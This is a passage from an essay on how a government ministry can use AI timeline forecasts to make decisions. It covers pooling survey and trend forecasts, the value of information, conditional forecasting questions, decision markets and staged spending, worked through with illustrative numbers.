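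Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one argument for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He still defended the curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that getting from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably far easier than getting from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because a system that can manage a century-long project has few skills left to learn. He had given superexponential growth a 45 percent probability. He said that someone who ruled it out but accepted the rest of the model would still get a more than 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

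Lifland conceded that having so many poorly supported inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast, but he still considered the model the least bad one available. That is a fair reason to consult it, but the best available model can still be too weak to justify an expensive policy.

Progress since then has been faster than the team expected. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4 percent chance. The acceleration is stronger evidence for early dates than for the curve, because AI assistance or a surge in spending could have sped up progress without longer tasks becoming inherently easier.

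The dispute hardly matters for some policies. If a measure to protect against superhuman coders were worth adopting at a probability of 5 percent, the figure of more than 10 percent would justify it even without the disputed curve. Justifying a measure with a threshold of one third would require much more of the model to be right.

### Combining the trend with the survey

The ministry now has a survey that suggests a low probability and a trend that suggests a high one. Suppose that after adjusting both to its own definition and deadline, it gets 10 percent from the survey and 50 percent from the trend. These figures and the calculations that follow are illustrative.

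The 50 percent is the rounded product of two probabilities. The ministry might give a 90 percent chance that models reach a work-year horizon in time, and a 55 percent chance that such models could also do most other valuable work. If it lowered the second figure to 25 percent, the trend would imply only about 23 percent, even if horizons were doubling just as fast.

The simplest way to pool two forecasts is to average their probabilities, weighted by how much the ministry trusts each. Equal weights give a probability of 30 percent. The expected loss is then 30 if the ministry waits and 32 if it prepares, so it waits. Preparing becomes the better choice only if the trend gets more than 58 percent of the weight.

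This kind of average suits a ministry that thinks one of the methods is right but doesn't know which. Another common rule is to average the logarithms of the odds, which would give 25 percent here. Averaging the two median dates would be worse than either, because it discards the probabilities the ministry needs.

Knowing which method to trust would reduce the ministry's expected loss from 30 to 25. The ministry would wait if it knew to trust the survey, with an expected loss of 10, and prepare if it knew to trust the trend, with an expected loss of 40. Each case is equally likely, so the average is 25. The ministry can compare this reduction of 5 with what it would gain from refining one of the forecasts.

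| Information (illustrative) | Pooled probability afterwards | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| A better survey, which moves its 10 percent up or down by 5 points | 27.5 or 32.5 percent | 0 |
| A better trend estimate, which moves its 50 percent up or down by 10 points | 25 or 35 percent | 0.5 |
| A test that identifies the right method 80 percent of the time | 18 or 42 percent | 2.6 |
| Certainty about which method is right | 10 or 50 percent | 5 |
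| Certainty about whether advanced AI will arrive | 0 or 100 percent | 12 |

The refinements are worth little because each moves the average by at most 5 points, while the two methods disagree by 40. Even an unreliable test of which method is right is worth more. But a test that is right only 60 percent of the time would be worth just 0.2, because it would barely take the ministry past its threshold.

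One possible test of whether the trend is a good guide to general ability is success on judgement-heavy work, which should rise soon only if the trend is a good guide. The 55 percent in the ministry's calculation should rise if that success begins to climb as steeply as success on programming, and fall if programming improves rapidly while other work does not. Another month of coding results would not distinguish between these cases.

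### When two forecasts agree

As with the weak studies described earlier, a second forecast that agrees with the first adds information only if it uses different evidence. Suppose the ministry starts at 25 percent and hears from two analysts, each of whose evidence alone would raise the probability to 30 percent. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives 35.5 percent, and the ministry should prepare. If both rely on the same report, the second analyst adds nothing and the probability is 30 percent. A ministry that counted the report twice would prepare when it should wait, raising its expected loss by 2.

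Most real cases fall in between. When two forecasts have errors of similar size, with a correlation of ρ between them, their average is as accurate as the average of

2 ÷ (1 + ρ) independent forecasts

Two forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.1 independent forecasts, and ten such forecasts are worth only about 1.2.

This is a reason to be cautious about the alarm of November 2026. Mother Jones collected warnings from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, and named METR's report as the most influential new evidence. The AI Futures Project calls the report the largest single influence on its revision, and Cotra works for METR. The agreement among the three shows how people who already took the risk seriously read one heavily redacted study, and doesn't amount to three separate measurements of Anthropic's progress.

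The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the people who answer surveys and trade in markets can read the models, and all of them see the same new systems. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are valuable partly because they come from a different source.

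The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 answered about three months before METR published its chart, so they can't have been repeating its trend. A survey taken today would be more up to date, but the ministry would need to know how many respondents had METR's chart in mind before treating their answers as a second opinion.

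## Commissioning forecasts that bear on the choice

So far the ministry has used forecasts that other people made for their own purposes, adjusting them to its own definition and deadline. It can also commission forecasts, but must then decide what to ask. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They give this as one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts, and they recommend conditional questions about how the future would differ if something else happened or if a government chose differently.

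### From the options to the question

The ministry should start from its options. Its choice between them depends on whether the probability of arrival within five years is above or below one third. Next, it should look for a nearer event that would move the probability across that threshold. It should then ask forecasters how likely the event is, and how likely arrival would be with and without it.

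Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should revise them if AI systems either complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

In this illustration, the ministry faces its usual losses but starts with a 20 percent probability of arrival instead of 25. It asks forecasters whether AI will automate more than half of the research at a leading AI company by the end of next year, and they think this is 30 percent likely. They put the probability of arrival at 40 percent if the research is automated and 11.4 percent if it isn't. Weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, these average to the ministry's 20 percent.

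If the event happens, the ministry should prepare, which costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 60 = 24. That saves 4, and the event has a 30 percent chance of happening, so the answer is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If preparing cost 30, the action threshold would be one half, and the answer would be worth nothing because the ministry would wait whether the probability was 40 or 11.4 percent.

The 1.2 is the value of learning, before the ministry has to choose, whether the event happens. If it had to choose sooner, it could use a forecast of the event instead. The ministry should prepare if forecasters put the event's probability above about 77 percent, because the probability of arrival is then more than one third.

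Simple arithmetic can rule out some questions. Learning that an event has happened can raise the probability of arrival to at most the starting probability divided by the probability of the event. If the ministry starts at 20 percent, learning that a 70 percent likely event has happened can raise its estimate to at most 29 percent, which is too low for it to prepare.

### Forecasting when decisions will be made

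Working backwards can also change which date is worth forecasting. A 2026 proposal is to forecast when people will make the decisions that matter most to how AI turns out, rather than when AI will arrive. Those decisions fall both before and after arrival. Forecasters would also weight each period by how much influence the forecast's user would have in it.

Its main example is someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

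| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative influence | Share weighted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 percent | 3 | 44 percent |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25 percent | 1 | 24 percent |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20 percent | 1 | 19 percent |
| After 2036 | 40 percent | 1/3 | 13 percent |

If she counts only the importance of the decisions, studying scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 and starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, so she should study. If she also weights the decisions by influence, studying scores about 61 and starting work now scores 87.

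The argument for the weights is that few people are working on the problem now, and that if AI comes soon, it is easier to tell which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. But the weights are rough guesses, and her choice depends on them. Studying is the better choice if her influence before 2029 would be less than 1.2 times her influence in the eight years after that. Finding out whether the ratio is below 1.2 would probably help her more than a better forecast of when AI will arrive.

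A ministry can apply the same idea to its own calendar. If it sets its budget in March and can't change it for three years, an event that nobody can confirm until June is a poor choice for a forecasting question, no matter how closely it is tied to arrival.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that was at least 10 percent likely and would raise that probability a lot. Most interviewees then named a second and third event at later dates, assuming each time that the earlier ones had happened. The result is a conditional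 tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of those that follow.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. One expert worried that AI would take away many people's control over their own lives. Several events would meet the criteria in the finished question, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for a year.

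Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list for careful forecasting. The superforecasters then rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

The researchers scored each question by how much its answer should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for an outcome with probability p is

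H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50 percent and 0 when the outcome is certain. The expected reduction is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Dividing this reduction by the current entropy gives a percentage of the maximum, which a question reaches only if its answer would settle the outcome.

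In the ministry's illustration, the entropy of a 20 percent chance of arrival is 0.722. If the event happens, the chance rises to 40 percent, which is closer to even, so the entropy rises to 0.971. If it doesn't happen, the entropy falls to 0.513. The average is 0.650, so asking the question removes 0.072, or about 10 percent of the uncertainty.

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions about 2040 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about extinction, rated some of the same questions.

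| Question | Origin | Probability of "yes", superforecasters | Share of maximum, superforecasters | Share of maximum, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6 percent | 6.34 percent | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, housing or the internet by 2030 | Interviews | 16 percent | 3.55 percent | 1.26 percent |
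| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | Interviews | 38 percent | 1.59 percent | 3.00 percent |
| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | Interviews | 34 percent | 0.37 percent | 14.71 percent |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | Platform | 53 percent | 0.14 percent | 4.19 percent |

The superforecasters thought human-machine parity about as likely as not, but on average its arrival would not have changed their estimates of extinction risk. A popular question about that arrival was therefore of almost no use to them in judging the risk, though the experts thought it much more informative. The question would also matter to the ministry, whose losses depend on the arrival itself.

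### How far to trust the ratings

The highest scores depend on single respondents. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5 percent chance that AI would shut many people out of their money or other parts of ordinary life, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if that happened. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum for that person. Without that answer, the group's average would have been about 0.5 percent instead of 3.55. The question about a million deaths also ranks high because of one respondent's strong opinion. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

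The comparison with the platforms gave the interview questions an advantage. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening for informativeness, and the same superforecasters had taken part in it. The researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity, and people had generally written those to predict something interesting in itself rather than something informative about extinction.

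The ratings also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check most of those expectations until 2030 or later. Some forecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may have caused these increases.

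The method is expensive too. The researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using AI to help.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), some of them from the institute, tried this second idea in *CruxBench*. They took 293 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket and, for each, asked eight AI models to propose a nearer question that would be settled within a given 30-day period. They then compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the nearer question was settled with its average in the 24 hours after.

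Only one answer to a question ever comes true, so they could not observe the expected reduction in uncertainty directly. Instead, they measured how far the price moved from p to p′ with the formula

p′ log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

On average, this equals the expected reduction if prices are well calibrated. In the ministry's case, it is 0.151 if the event happens and 0.038 if it doesn't, and the weighted average is again 0.072.

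The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than chance. Even so, giving three other AI models the answers to the best model's questions improved their average Brier score on the original questions from 0.198 to 0.176.

Small differences in wording greatly changed a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Polymarket users bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model's question was whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved sharply when the police arrested two men, so the first question scored 0.135. The second scored 0.002 because charges followed four days later, when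 traders had already reacted. An official commissioning forecasts should therefore ask about the earliest event that would reveal the news.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have caused some of the price movements. They tested only past events, so they left out the newest models, whose training data might have included the outcomes. The test doesn't show that AI can find good questions about events decades away, which have no such record of prices and outcomes.

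### Uncertainty removed and losses avoided

Both studies call their measure "value of information", although, like Shannon's theory, it leaves out the consequences that Howard thought essential. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term as decision analysts do, for a reduction in expected loss. The two meanings coincide for a forecaster who decides only what probability to state and is paid according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, but they can differ for a ministry choosing a policy.

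The question about automated research removes 10 percent of the ministry's uncertainty regardless of the cost of preparation, but its value to the ministry depends on that cost. One comparison is a question that has a one-third chance of ruling out arrival within five years and would otherwise raise the probability to 30 percent.

| Question (illustrative, starting at 20 percent) | Uncertainty removed | Value if preparing costs 10 | Value if preparing costs 20 | Value if preparing costs 30 |
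|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the probability to 40 percent or lowers it to 11.4 | 10 percent | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Raises the probability to 30 percent or lowers it to 0 | 19 percent | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

A ministry that ranked the questions by how much uncertainty each would remove would pick the second. At its usual cost of 20, that would be the same mistake as hiring Ana instead of Ben because her Brier score is better.

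The ministry can still reasonably shortlist questions by how much a forecast would reduce uncertainty. It can then use its own losses to work out what each question on the list is worth.

### When the condition is a policy

The interviewees in the conditional-trees study could name any event that would indicate a higher risk of extinction, even if the event wouldn't help cause it. An event doesn't have to be a cause to be a useful warning sign, just as a falling barometer is useful to a sailor although it doesn't cause storms.

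A conditional forecast of a policy is different, because the ministry wants to know what the policy would do. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. The policy cuts the chance of serious harm from 40 to 30 percent in a dangerous world and from 10 to 5 percent in a calm one. The government can see some signs of danger, so it adopts the policy in 80 percent of dangerous worlds and 20 percent of calm ones. These are the results in 1,000 such worlds.

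| | Dangerous worlds | Calm worlds | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the policy | 400, with harm in 120 | 100, with harm in 5 | 125 in 500, or 25 percent |
| Government does not adopt it | 100, with harm in 40 | 400, with harm in 40 | 80 in 500, or 16 percent |

The policy lowers the average risk of harm by 7.5 points, from 25 percent if the government never adopts it to 17.5 percent if it adopts it in every world. A forecaster who can't tell which world she is in should say that harm is 25 percent likely if the government adopts the policy and 16 percent likely if it doesn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an official who treated the difference between them as the policy's effect would conclude that it raises the risk by 9 points and reject it.

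Statisticians call this confounding. Danger makes both the policy and the harm more likely, so if the government has adopted the policy, the world is probably dangerous.

### Finding the effect of the policy

Confounding would disappear if the government chose at random. It would then adopt the policy equally often in dangerous and calm worlds, and the two conditional forecasts would be 17.5 and 25 percent. Governments are unlikely to decide a major policy at random, but they might randomise a small share of decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He thinks this would do much less harm than sometimes adopting a policy that nobody wanted.

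A reader objected in the comments that the forecasts would have to be specifically about the random decisions, and the example supports this objection. If the government randomly rejected 5 percent of the policies it meant to adopt, the chance of harm across all the worlds without the policy would be 16.9 percent, barely different from before. Among the random rejections alone, it would be 34 percent. The chance was 25 percent where the policy went ahead, so this comparison correctly shows that the policy reduces the chance of harm by 9 points in the worlds where the government wants it.

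A second remedy is to make the forecasts just before the decision, using everything the government knows. The bias arises because the government can see signs of danger that the forecasters can't. If the forecasters also knew that the world was dangerous, they would forecast 30 percent with the policy and 40 percent without it. Hanson recommends clearly announcing when the decision will be made and letting insiders take part in the forecasting. That may be difficult for a security programme, where the most important evidence is often secret.

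The ministry can also ask forecasters directly about causes. It would ask how likely harm would be if the government adopted the policy regardless of what it learned about the danger, and how likely harm would be if it rejected the policy regardless. The Forecasting Research Institute's plan for forecasting projects includes a similar stage, where experts and skilled forecasters estimate which policies would most reduce a risk and what they would cost. Nobody can fully score the answers, because the government will follow only one of the two courses. This is still probably the most practical remedy for a single large decision. The ministry should ask forecasters to explain how they think the policy would work, so that it can check whether they have treated adoption as a sign of danger.

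### Decision markets

Hanson has argued since 1999 that markets should supply forecasts of outcomes conditional on the policy chosen. In *Decision Markets for Policy Advice*, he says that lack of information is arguably the main cause of bad policy, and that officials ignore much of what is already known and neglect ways of producing more information. Speculative markets produce public estimates of future events as a by-product of trading.

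*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of prediction markets, one for each option, and a rule for choosing an option based on their forecasts. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* use the example of moving troops. Suppose traders pay 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the government moves the troops, and 10 cents for one that pays a dollar if it moves them and war follows. The implied probability of war if the troops move is then 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. The government can compare this with the probability of war if the troops stay. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

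He has also proposed a test using markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He guessed that setting them up would cost about $1 million. It is easy to tell whether a chief executive has left, and the effect on the company shows fairly soon.

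The blogger Dynomight objects that decision markets suffer from confounding, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders learn which kind B is a day before the markets close. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Before traders learn this, a bet on B is nearly riskless, because if B always lands tails, the organiser won't flip it and will refund the bettors. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment with real traders, they bid the price of B far above that of A, although A was slightly more likely to land heads.

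The prices were right by the time the market closed, so Dynomight devised a version in which the organiser may close the market without warning and is equally likely to close it first or reveal the truth about B first. If the market closes early, a fair price for B is about 74 cents until the close, and the organiser would flip the worse coin.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are misleading, but replies that the problem arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with waiting as one of the options. This works if the prices already include everything that will affect the choice. That is less clear when many traders each hold a little private information, because the market's approval would itself reveal some of what the others knew.

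Even traders with no stake in the policy may want to mislead. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader can sometimes profit by getting the government to choose a worse option. Suppose policy A has a 70 percent chance of success and is priced correctly, while policy B has a 60 percent chance but its price implies only 10 percent. If the last trader corrects B's price to 60 percent, the government chooses A and cancels all bets on B, so she earns nothing. If she pushes it to 71 percent, the government chooses B, and she is paid for moving the price much closer to B's true chance. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) also warns that decision markets can reward false reports and manipulation.

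Randomizing the choice can also remove this incentive. If every option has some chance of being chosen, and winning bets pay more the smaller that chance was, a trader expects to earn as much as she would in separate, ordinary prediction markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that the government can still give the best-looking option most of the probability. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to deciding which scientific studies to repeat. For example, if each study had a 5 percent chance of selection, payoffs for the selected studies would be multiplied by 20.

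If the ministry starts at its usual 25 percent, a 5 percent chance of preparing when waiting looks better would raise its expected loss by only 0.25. But traders would have their money tied up in bets on preparation that were cancelled 95 percent of the time, and might not bother to correct small errors. The ministry would also have to carry out a programme it thought mistaken if the random draw selected preparation. A research funder choosing among hundreds of studies can accept that more easily than a ministry making one large decision.

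## Deciding in stages instead of forecasting further ahead

So far the ministry has looked for forecasts good enough to decide whether to pay for its whole programme now. It could instead pay for the first part, watch for a sign that advanced AI is close, and pay for the rest only if the sign appears. This is a staged option, which means spending a little now while keeping the right to do more later. The ministry's numbers and all calculations based on them are again illustrative.

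### Adding a staged option to the ministry's choice

The staged option costs 3 now, which might pay for detailed plans, a site and a few people to follow AI development. If a warning sign appears in time, the ministry pays another 17 and gets the same protection as if it had prepared from the start. The sign appears in 70 percent of cases where advanced AI arrives within five years and in 20 percent of cases where it doesn't.

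| Total loss under the staged option (illustrative) | Warning sign appears in time | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives within five years | 3 + 17 + 40 = 60 | 3 + 100 = 103 |
| Advanced AI does not arrive within five years | 3 + 17 = 20 | 3 |

If AI arrives, the average loss is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 103 = 72.9. If it doesn't, the average loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4. When the probability of arrival is p, therefore,

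expected loss of the staged option = 72.9p + 6.4(1 − p) = 6.4 + 66.5p

At a probability of 25 percent, this is 23.0, which is better than waiting (25) or preparing now (30). The staged option is best for every probability from 19 to 51 percent.

| Probability of arrival (illustrative) | Wait | Prepare now | Staged option | Value of perfect information without the staged option | Value of perfect information with it |
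|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 24 | 13.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 25 | 30 | 23.0 | 10 | 8.0 |
| One third | 33.3 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 40 | 39.7 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 75 percent | 75 | 50 | 56.3 | 5 | 5 |

Two officials who put the probability at 20 percent and 50 percent should now make the same choice. Above 51 percent, the ministry would want to finish the programme even if no sign appeared, so it has no reason to hold back the 17.

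The staged option lowers the value of perfect information most at the old action threshold of one third, from 13.3 to 8.6. When the survey implies 10 percent and the trend 50, it also lowers the value of learning which to trust, from 5 to 1.5. The ministry would stage its spending at both the pooled 30 percent and the trend's 50, so learning that the trend is right would not change its decision.

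The answers researchers gave in the December 2024 survey implied a probability of about 19 percent, before any correction for the ministry's looser definition or for progress since then. That is right at the lower edge of the range, so almost any upward correction would justify staging. Corrections would have to add about 32 points before the ministry should prepare in full, compared with 15 when it could only prepare or wait.

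The warning sign is exactly as reliable as the forecasting team's report, which was worth 4 when delivered before the choice. Staging beats waiting by only 2 because the ministry spends 3 even in the 67.5 percent of cases where no sign appears.

### Why keeping a choice open is valuable

Economists first worked out the value of postponing an irreversible choice while studying nature conservation, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and in work by Claude Henry from the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the model. In each of two periods, a decision maker chooses whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, and the decision maker learns what each use is worth only at the start of the second period.

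Suppose the land will be worth 10 in the second period if it is developed by then, and developing it now also earns 2 in the first period. Preserved land earns nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 in the second. An owner who expects to learn nothing more would choose development in either period, because 10 exceeds the average of 8, so she develops now and gets 12 in total. An owner who will learn the value of preservation by the second period can preserve the land now, then develop it if that value is 0 and keep it preserved if it is 16. This plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13 on average, so she should wait.

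Without learning, postponing would have been worth 10. The extra 3 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information that the owner gains by putting off an irreversible step:

quasi-option value = average value of the best later choice once the truth is known − value of the later choice that is best on average

The value of being able to postpone a decision and learn more can never be negative, because an owner who learns the truth is free to ignore it. The OECD gives three conditions for including this value in a cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher adds that the freedom to postpone and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because of the other. For example, a ministry that has to fix its spending for five years gains nothing from a warning in year two.

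Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. Fisher argued that their option value was the same as the conservationists', but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on later work showing that the two differ. The difference can change a decision. In the example, developing now instead of never is worth 12 − 8 = 4. An official who compared that 4 with the quasi-option value of 3 would develop the land by mistake, because she would have overlooked that even an owner who learns nothing can still develop later, which is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the gain over never acting exceeds the sum of these two values, here 3 + 2 = 5. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from postponing, which is 13 − 12 = 1.

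Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land. This may not hold for AI. If nobody tests new systems for the abilities that matter, a government may never get the warning it is waiting for, which is why part of the ministry's first payment goes to monitoring.

Uncertainty can be a reason either to delay an environmental policy or to adopt it sooner, as Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Waiting for better information avoids committing money that can't be recovered, but it also risks environmental damage that can be permanent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it can favour acting too early or too late.

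In Pindyck's basic model, the cost of a unit of pollution drifts unpredictably over time, and a government can pay a fixed sum to stop all further emissions. Ordinary analysis would approve the policy once the cost of pollution reached a certain level. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the cost is γ ÷ (γ − 1) times as high. If the cost has no upward or downward trend, γ is the positive solution of

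½σ² × γ(γ − 1) = r

where σ is the yearly volatility of the cost and r is the discount rate. With a volatility of 20 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, γ is 2, so pollution has to become twice as costly before the government should act. Greater volatility raises the bar further. Pindyck also reports a result by Charles Kolstad for pollution that never disperses. If reducing emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. If it does involve one, uncertainty can push early emissions either way.

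The ministry faces the same conflict. It can't recover the 20 it spends on preparing, and it can't undo the loss of 100 if AI arrives when it is unprepared. Staging puts less money at risk but leaves the ministry exposed in 30 percent of the cases where AI arrives.

### Forecasts that keep arriving

The ministry example has one warning sign and one later decision. Real officials keep receiving new forecasts and can adjust their policies repeatedly. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen asked how much a decision maker in that position needs to know about the distant future.

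Their 2017 working paper begins with the head of a disaster relief organisation on the American east coast. On a Sunday evening she learns that a hurricane in the mid-Atlantic will probably reach land on Friday. The forecast of the storm's position is quite precise for Monday and Tuesday but very imprecise for Friday. She makes some initial plans anyway, knowing that she will get a new forecast the next day and that changing her plans will cost money. Sunday's forecast for Friday matters less than it seems, because by Thursday she will have a much better one.

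Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, turn this into a general model. In each period there is a best level of some activity, such as a tax rate or a stock of protective equipment. The decision maker doesn't know it exactly, and she pays both for missing it and for changing course:

loss in one period = ½ × (chosen level − best level)² + ½ × α × (change from the previous level)²

The parameter α sets the size of the penalty for adjustment. Because the change is squared, one large adjustment incurs a larger penalty than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the decision-maker has a reason to look ahead. Each period, she receives new forecasts for all future periods, and their accuracy can vary with how far ahead they look.

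Her best policy is a weighted average of her present level and her expectations for each period. When α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and she discounts the future by 5 percent per period, their formula gives her present level 58 percent of the weight. Current conditions get 19 percent, the next period 11 percent and the one after that 6 percent, and the weights keep shrinking at the same rate for later periods.

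The model still seems to favour long-range forecasting when we consider each improvement in accuracy by itself. The distant future is more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it, and an early warning lets policymakers adjust gradually, at lower cost. Suppose uncertainty, measured by variance, grows by about 5 percent with each further period. With the same adjustment costs and discounting, a small improvement in accuracy five periods ahead is then worth about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement one period ahead.

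The result changes once the forecasts can substitute for one another. Millner and Heyen give the decision maker a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts at all distances. She puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment is very expensive. A forecast made ten periods ahead is useful, but she will receive nine more forecasts of the same period before it arrives. If her short-range forecasts are accurate, she can use them to correct earlier mistakes about each distant event as it gets closer.

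A period in the model is the time between forecast updates. Four periods is one year if the ministry reviews AI progress every quarter, but four years, most of its five-year horizon, if it reviews progress annually. The discounting and the cost of adjustment per period would also change, so the model doesn't directly give a number of years.

Real hurricane forecasts gave a similar result. Millner and Heyen looked at 45 years of improvements in predicting the paths of Atlantic storms. Errors had fallen most at long range, but for many decision makers, most of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range. According to the American Economic Association's account of their work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), modern three-day forecasts of a storm's path are more accurate than one-day forecasts were 40 years earlier.

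"Prediction: The Long and the Short of It", the version Millner and Heyen published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2021, says in its abstract that short-range predictability "can be much more important" than long-range predictability, even when adjustment costs and long-range uncertainty are large. Millner and Heyen make an exception for one-shot decisions. A farmer who has chosen a crop, for example, can't plant something else if the weather turns out badly two months later, so she needs a good forecast for the whole season.

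Two of their other assumptions also fit AI poorly. The first is that being too high is as bad as being too low, and that no state of the world is worse than another. The second is that the decision maker can't influence what she is forecasting. They think the second assumption suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world as a whole deciding how much to emit. It likewise suits a small country preparing for AI, but not a government that can speed up or restrain the leading developers.

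The ministry's own numbers support the same conclusion without those assumptions. With a perfect warning sign, one that always appears in time before an arrival and never otherwise, the staged option would have an expected loss of 17.3, compared with 15 if the ministry knew the truth today. Making the present sign perfect is worth 5.8, nearly three quarters of what perfect information is worth now. At 25 percent, a ministry that can stage its spending therefore has good reason to put much of its research budget into recognising AI's approach and less into estimating its date.

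### When staging fails

The staged option depends on a warning that comes early enough to use. If a little over a quarter of the warnings before an arrival came too late, the ministry would catch only about 52 percent of arrivals, and at a starting probability of 25 percent the staged option would be no better than waiting. That assumes the ministry recognises a late warning and saves the 17. If it spent the 17 on protection that could no longer work, the staged option would be worse than waiting.

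How early the sign must appear depends on the slowest part of the programme. If a secure data centre takes two years to build, the ministry needs a sign two years before arrival, unless the first payment covers the slow part. The ministry might buy the site and order specialised hardware at once, then leave staffing and installation for later, but that makes the first payment larger. If the total stays at 20, staging beats waiting only if the first payment is below about 6, so a programme that needs half its budget up front isn't worth staging at 25 percent.

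Staging relies on a warning sign that misses three arrivals in ten, so preparing now is better when a missed arrival would do enough harm. If AI's arrival would cost an unprepared ministry more than about 193, rather than 100, preparing now would be better than staging at a 25 percent probability of arrival, with the warning sign and other costs unchanged. People who think an unprepared arrival would be catastrophic can therefore reject staging without claiming that AI will arrive soon.

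Deciding in stages can also fail in labour policy when change is sudden, even where governments have already built the means to deliver support. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI rapidly automated a wide range of mental work, jobs might disappear so quickly that retraining and moving to new industries would not be enough. They also think governments should fund AI research, training and computing steadily, whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. In Millner and Heyen's terms, the cost of adjusting this funding is so high that the best policy barely changes in response to news.

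### How disaster funds decide when to act

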